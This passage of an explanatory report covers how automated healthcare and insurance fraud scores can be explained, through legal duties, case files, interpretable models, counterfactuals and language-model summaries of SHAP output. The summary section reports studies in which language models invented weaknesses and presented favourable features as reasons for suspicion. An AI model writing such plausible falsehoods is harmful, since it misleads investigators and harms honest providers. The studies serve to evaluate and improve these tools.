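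In February 2025, the Court ruled on how a company must explain an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract that cost about €10 a month, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and found it too low. She asked how it had reached that result. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

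A SHAP panel does not contain that information, because a feature's share is not the amount by which the score would change without that feature. A payer that copied the share into its letter would mislead the doctor on the question the Court had in mind. To answer that question, the payer would have to run the model again with different data.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court said that a company that objects on this ground must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This procedure could also work for fraud models, since a judge could inspect a detection threshold without it being revealed to the suspect.

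The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't clearly cover all claims-fraud tools. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits and services, including healthcare, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A public insurer's tool for recovering money from patients could therefore be covered. The list also includes some profiling by law enforcement, and risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, which would matter if a fraud score affected someone's premium. A private insurer's tool that only ranks providers for review is probably outside all of these categories. The Act's express exemption for detecting financial fraud applies only to the entry on credit scoring.

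If a tool is high-risk, the people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The organisation using the tool must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An attribution explains part of the system's role but not the rest of the decision.

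The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on this list and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little effect before then, but the GDPR rulings already apply.

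### What insurers disclose and withhold

Dutch insurers have had to work out a practical answer because their trade association's ethical framework binds its members. Before using a system, insurers must consider how best to explain its results to customers. Customers must also be able to ask for human intervention and get an explanation. Van den Berg and colleagues interviewed five experts from four organisations in 2023 about how this works in fraud detection. The interviews covered non-life insurance, so the findings apply only partly to healthcare claims.

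A detailed account of the features a model uses could serve as a "recipe" for avoiding detection. A supplier that learned the model flags claims when they more than double in a quarter could increase its false claims by 90 percent to stay below that threshold. Insurers also worry about exposing intellectual property and private data. The flag being explained may also be wrong, or a customer may mistake the explanation for the cause of the decision.

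Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch, because the customer is often the only person who knows that a record is wrong. The insurers have responded so far by keeping their models fairly simple. They mainly use the models to sort claims by suspicion, often together with written rules. One insurer had a student try neural networks but did not adopt them, partly because staff couldn't understand why the method selected certain features. A head of anti-fraud said it was better to miss some fraud than to be less ethical, explainable and transparent. These accounts come from managers describing their own companies, so customers might disagree.

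The same manager worried about investigators who "keep on digging" for something that could point to fraud, and hoped that data would give them a broader view. Another expert said that training investigators took more effort than building the model. Both remarks concern what investigators do with a flag, which matters more to a wrongly suspected customer than the form of the explanation.

Insurers can avoid much of the conflict by separating facts about the supplier from facts about the model. An insurer can tell a supplier that it doubts 140 deliveries in March because patients say nothing arrived. The supplier can answer that without learning the model's thresholds or weights. The investigator can see the full panel, and a regulator or judge can see the model in confidence. The difficult cases are those where the insurer has only the score, and in those cases it shouldn't stop payments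 yet.

### What a case file should record

A file has to let someone who was not there reconstruct the decision, perhaps two years later, after the payer has retrained the model twice. These entries would cover most of what the investigator, the provider and an appeal body might need:

| Entry | What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | The value, the date, the threshold, and whether it is a calibrated probability or only a ranking | A score of 0.74 need not mean a 74 percent chance of fraud |
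| Model | The version, the training period, and the source of its labels | A later version may score the same provider differently |
| Inputs | The feature values as they stood that day, and the data they came from | An error in the data may explain the flag |
| Attribution | A copy of the panel as shown, with the method, settings and units | A rerun may list other reasons |
| Baseline | The comparison group, its average score and the date of its data | "High volume" means little without it |
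| Investigator's evidence | Calls, visits and records, including anything that favours the provider | Only this can support a finding about conduct |
| Decision | Who decided and when, on what legal ground, and which milder actions they considered | Someone has to answer for it by name |
| Provider's side | The notice, the reply, and what the payer did about it | A reviewer can see whether anyone considered the reply |

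Software can fill in the entries about the model, but the investigator has to gather the evidence, so that entry is the most likely to be thin when the queue is long. Eight complete lines about the model and only one about the supplier may indicate to a supervisor that the investigator did little checking beyond the flag.

For the invented catheter supplier, a usable entry might read: "Model version 14 gave the supplier a score of 0.74 on March 3. The threshold was 0.60. The baseline was suppliers in the same region, whose average score was 0.10. The main factor was growth in catheter claims. On March 5 and 6 we called 40 patients. Of the 31 we reached, 27 said they had received no catheters and four said they had. The supplier's address was a locked storage unit. We considered prepayment review and rejected it because new claims were arriving at $2 million a day."

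Before signing, the supervisor can cross out everything that came from the model and read what is left. Here the patients, the storage unit and the rate of billing would still support a suspension. If the only remaining line were "claims grew by 900 percent", the investigator should make the calls before the supervisor signs.

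## Alternatives to explaining an opaque score afterwards

An agency doesn't have to attach SHAP or LIME to a score that nobody can follow. It can use an interpretable model, whose own structure people can read, or it can show the investigator something other than a feature attribution. The alternatives solve different problems:

| Alternative | Problem it removes | Problem it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
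| Interpretable model | The explanation may misdescribe the model or vary between runs | Reasons can change after retraining, and the labels may be wrong |
| Peer comparison | The investigator can't check the reasons without the model | The peer group may not suit this provider |
| Counterfactual | A feature's share doesn't show what correcting it would do | Several different changes may each remove the flag |
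| Similar past cases | The reasons say nothing about how such cases ended | There may be few cases, with unreliable outcomes |
| Summary by a language model | Panels are hard to read | The attribution's faults remain, and the summary can add its own |

### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature a number of points that depends only on that feature's value, then adds up the points. The best-known modern version, the explainable boosting machine, learns the points with small trees that each use one feature. Training cycles through the features thousands of times, and each new tree corrects a little of the remaining error. The trees for one feature add up to a curve that shows the points for every value. The software then adds a limited number of terms for pairs of features that interact strongly.

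Suppose such a model scores the invented catheter supplier, with points in log-odds:

| Feature | This supplier | Points | Points for other values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting level | | −3.00 | |
| Growth in catheter claims | 900% | +1.70 | +0.50 for 50 to 200%, −0.30 below 50% |
| Patients over 100 miles away | 62% | +1.00 | +0.40 for 10 to 50%, −0.20 below 10% |
| Months since a change of owner | 2 | +0.70 | −0.10 for six or more |
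| Growth above 200% and a new owner | Yes | +0.65 | 0 otherwise |
| Total | | 1.05 | |

A total of 1.05 gives a score of 0.74, above the threshold of 0.60. These points are the calculation itself, so they can't misdescribe it, and they are the same every time. If the investigator discovers that the owner actually changed three years ago, the ownership points fall to −0.10 and the pair term to 0. The investigator can then work out by hand that the new total is −0.40, which gives a score of 0.40, so the flag should be removed.

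SHAP would also work well on an additive model without pairwise interaction terms, because much of its unreliability comes from interactions between features. An explainable boosting machine includes only a few interactions and shows them separately.

Correlated features are still a problem. If the numbers of claims and patients always grow together, retraining could move points from one to the other. A model with 50 features also has 50 curves to read, plus any terms for pairs of features.

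People have a better chance of noticing when a readable model has learned something false. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an additive model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death, because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively. Doctors could see the error in the model and correct it. In a fraud model, positive points for "Florida" would be just as visible, though someone would still have to realise that the points might reflect where prosecutors are active.

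### Rule lists

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, which software can learn from past cases. The first rule that applies decides the result. A short list for equipment suppliers might read:

1. If claims grew by more than 200 percent in a quarter and the owner changed within six months, flag the supplier.
2. Otherwise, if more than half of the patients live over 100 miles away and fewer than 20 percent had seen the ordering doctor before, flag it.
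3. Otherwise, don't flag it.

The catheter supplier meets the first rule, so its distant patients have no effect on the result. The agency can also track how often each rule's flags are right. If 120 of the last 200 suppliers that met the first rule turned out to be fraudulent, the investigator knows that such flags have been right 60 percent of the time, which a SHAP panel doesn't show.

Because the cut-offs are hard, the first rule misses a supplier with a new owner and growth of 199 percent. A slightly different set of training cases can also produce a different list of rules.

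### Rudin's argument and the cost in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

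Rudin also argues that a model need not be opaque to be accurate. When data are structured and the features are meaningful, she argues, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones, and being able to read the model helps analysts find errors in the data. Where many models fit about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well.

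Her first argument is strong against LIME, which uses a linear model to imitate the original, but weaker against exact TreeSHAP values, which correctly divide one score among the input features without trying to imitate the model.

The evidence on accuracy mostly supports using an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On credit card fraud, the documentation for Microsoft's InterpretML software reports a ranking score (AUC) of about 0.98 for both the explainable boosting machine, which is interpretable, and XGBoost, which is not. Microsoft developed the explainable boosting machine, so it is not a neutral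 source. Neither comparison used healthcare fraud data.

Even a small loss of accuracy would matter when fraud is rare. In the base-rate example, a model caught 600 of 1,000 fraudulent providers and wrongly flagged 2 percent of 99,000 honest ones. If an interpretable model caught the same 600 but wrongly flagged 2.5 percent, investigators would have 495 more honest providers to clear. Before choosing, an agency can train both kinds of model on the same data and compare how much fraud each finds in the number of cases its staff can investigate. If the difference is negligible, the agency has little reason to keep the opaque model.

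### Peer comparisons

A peer comparison shows how a provider differs from similar ones. For the catheter supplier, it might show that 62 percent of patients live over 100 miles away, compared with a median of 9 percent among 180 suppliers in the region. The investigator can check these figures in the billing records without knowing anything about the model. But the figures don't explain the score, since the model may not use distance.

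The example of the Belgian general practitioners who assisted surgeons shows that the choice of peers matters as much as the choice of a SHAP baseline. A provider may also look expensive or unusual only because it treats sicker people, according to Adam Hearn, a data scientist at the actuarial firm Milliman, who spoke to GovCIO Media & Research.

Analysts can adjust a clinic's expected cost for how sick its patients are. Suppose a clinic costs $1,500 per patient and its peers cost $1,000, but its patients' diagnoses predict costs 40 percent above average. The expected cost is then $1,400, and the clinic is only 7 percent above it. But the diagnoses also come from claims. A clinic that exaggerates its patients' illnesses raises its own expected cost, so the adjustment can hide fraud.

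### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a change to the record that would bring the score below the threshold. The software looks for the smallest such change by trying altered records on the model. For the supplier scored by the additive model, four possible changes give these results:

| Change to the record | New score | Still flagged at 0.60? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner last changed six or more months ago | 0.40 | No |
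| Claims grew by 50 to 200% | 0.31 | No |
| Fewer than 10% of patients live over 100 miles away | 0.46 | No |
| Between 10 and 50% of patients live over 100 miles away | 0.61 | Yes |

Every line is correct because the scores come from the model, and the method works equally well on an opaque model. It is most useful when the investigator doubts part of the record and wants to know whether the flag depends on that part.

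Three of the four changes remove the flag, though, so if a tool displays only one, the selection is somewhat arbitrary, and another search method might produce a different one. Some changes are also unrealistic, because a supplier that grew tenfold by billing for patients across the country could hardly have grown as much with local patients alone.

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) links counterfactuals to people's ability to contest a decision. An honest supplier could use a counterfactual to spot a wrong ownership date, but the same counterfactual would show a dishonest supplier how to avoid a flag.

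### Similar past cases

An investigator could also see the most similar past providers and how their cases ended. For the catheter supplier, the five closest might include three that never delivered, one that had taken over a competitor's customers, and one whose case closed without a finding. This is the only alternative that shows the outcomes of past cases, and it also suggests innocent explanations to check.

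Three out of five is very little evidence, since it is compatible with a true fraud rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent among such suppliers. The outcomes are also past decisions by the agency, so they have the same biases as any labels taken from those decisions, and they exist only for providers that someone chose to investigate.

"Similar" also needs a definition. Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, built a tool for payment fraud that puts all features on a common scale and measures the distance between two transactions as

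d(i, j) = √( (1/p) × Σ (zᵢₖ − zⱼₖ)² )

where p is the number of features and zᵢₖ is the scaled value of feature k for transaction i. Every feature counts equally, so a dozen trivial ones can outweigh the one that matters. The tool picks the ten closest transactions whose scores differ from the target's by at least 0.2, then subtracts their average SHAP values from the target's.

In one simulated case, the target transaction scored 0.93 and its comparison group averaged 0.38. The customer's one-day and seven-day averages explained the difference. An ordinary SHAP list would have put the transaction amount first, even though it raised the score for both. In claims review, the same method could show why one fast-growing supplier scored far higher than others with similar billing, but investigators would still need the suppliers' outcomes to conclude anything about fraud.

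Insurers can also train a second model on past verdicts about flagged claims. Zitouni, Postema and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in fraud detection*, a Milliman briefing on work for a Dutch health insurer, point out that SHAP doesn't directly help investigators detect false positives. They therefore trained another model only on flagged claims, to predict which flags were mistakes, and applied SHAP to that model.

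This at least explains what the investigator wants to know. But it needs reliable verdicts on past flags, and SHAP's other weaknesses apply to the second model too. If the second model can separate right flags from wrong ones, the insurer should also use it to re-rank the queue. Zitouni and colleagues say the approach can substantially reduce review time, but the briefing gives no figures.

### Milliman's competition entry

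Milliman's winning design in the 2025 CMS competition combines several of these ideas. It gives each provider a single score made up of behavioural, network and financial anomalies. According to CMS, the score is weighted and scaled by financial value, and it sorts providers into risk tiers for triage. A dashboard shows investigators which measures raised a provider's score, and an "Evidence Package" for every provider contains data explaining each component. Milliman calls this a "glass box".

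If the composite is a simple sum of its parts, the breakdown is as faithful as an additive model's points. But a part labeled "network anomaly" may itself come from a complicated calculation, and neither CMS's report nor Milliman's announcement gives the formula. Hearn says the algorithm is deterministic, so it should at least give the same result for the same input.

Milliman's performance claims are about money. In the 5 percent sample of Medicare patients, it found $870 million in payments to the most anomalous 0.5 percent of providers, which it scales up to $17.4 billion in "potential financial exposure" for the whole programme. The top tier, 0.16 percent of providers, accounts for $14.9 billion of that. These are payments to providers that look unusual, not estimates of fraud. The concentration is unsurprising, since scaling the score by financial value favours providers that bill a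 lot.

The company says its model independently identified providers under Justice Department investigation. It doesn't say how many, or how many would have appeared in a random list of equally large providers. It also says the design aims to reduce false positives and helps investigators work faster. The official report gives no false-positive rate and describes no test with investigators, so there is no public evidence yet for either benefit.

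### Summaries written by language models

Some finalists used large language models. KPMG gave its model the output of a policy graph and an analysis of billing over time, to produce text that investigators could act on. MindPetal gave an AI agent its network data, told it to act as a CMS claims investigator, and asked it to show its work. MindPetal says the agent's findings corroborated its earlier analysis, but this is weak confirmation because the agent worked from the same data.

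In March 2026, GAO reported that neither Medicare nor the private payers it interviewed were using generative AI to identify fraud. Some worried that it would produce biased leads or invent results. The main public change since then came in May 2026, when the health department said it would use ChatGPT and other AI tools to analyse audit reports from all 50 states, according to AP (2026). The aim is to find problems in state programmes and other recipients of federal money, not to flag Medicare claims. An agency could also use language models to write up flagged claims without changing how it detects fraud.

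A language model's summary of an attribution can at best repeat the attribution correctly. When conditional SHAP attributed 16.2 points to distant patients, a feature the scoring model never used, even a faithful summary would have repeated the false claim that distance raised the score. A language model given only the attribution and the provider's data cannot detect this error. Anything it adds about how the scoring model produced the score is a guess, and fluent wording makes the guess hard to spot.

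Summaries often fall short even of that limit. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five language models to explain the top three SHAP features for 400 people with unfavourable predictions about credit, work or education. They checked whether each summary gave the right value for a feature, the right direction of its effect, and the right order of importance:

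| Language model | Value correct | Direction correct | Rank correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

If errors were independent, gpt-4o-mini would get all three directions right in about 36 percent of summaries, compared with 96 percent for claude-sonnet-4-6. More expensive models did better, and newer ones may well do better still.

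The errors followed a pattern. In 86 percent of the mistakes about direction, the summary presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad result. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these "plausible falsehoods". When all three top features favoured a student, two of the models sometimes invented a weakness, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class.

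In claims review, this kind of error would harm honest providers. The catheter supplier's panel included two small points in its favour: its 11 years in Medicare and its patients' earlier visits to the ordering doctor. If a summary presented either as a reason for suspicion, the investigator would lose the information that might make them hesitate.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, by He and Martens (2026), tested a way to correct errors in written summaries of SHAP results. Of the 100 initial summaries in the worst of four runs, each covering four SHAP features, 31 contained at least one error. A program compared each summary with the SHAP table and sent any errors back to a language model for correction. The best version left three faulty summaries. Adding an agent to make the text flow better left 28 with reported errors, because its edits sometimes changed the order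 of the features or reversed an effect to suit common sense.

Coverage is a weaker test, because a summary can mention every important feature and still misstate the direction of each one's effect. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical predictions, the summaries covered features that made up about 94 percent of the total SHAP attribution.

Dou and Cao also used a language model to write up their comparisons. When the model chose its own method, it used SHAP in only 52.8 percent of 900 runs and never linked its statements to recorded evidence. With a fixed procedure and an automatic check, all 900 runs passed. The unguided model had never received the procedure, so the setup partly guaranteed this difference. The check covers consistency with the evidence but not whether the diagnosis is useful, and no fraud analysts took part.

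The only test here of whether summaries improve decisions found no benefit. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on forecasts of household electricity use. Summaries of SHAP values raised reported confidence but didn't improve accuracy on any task. The rise in confidence apparently came from the added text, regardless of its content. The judges were language models standing in for people, so the result is only weak evidence about investigators, but it matches the human experiments in which SHAP panels raised confidence without improving accuracy.

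For a short panel, an agency may not need a language model. Software can fill in a fixed sentence, such as "Growth in catheter claims (900 percent) raised the score by 0.34." Ten such sentences in a row are dull to read, but the value, direction and order will always match the panel.
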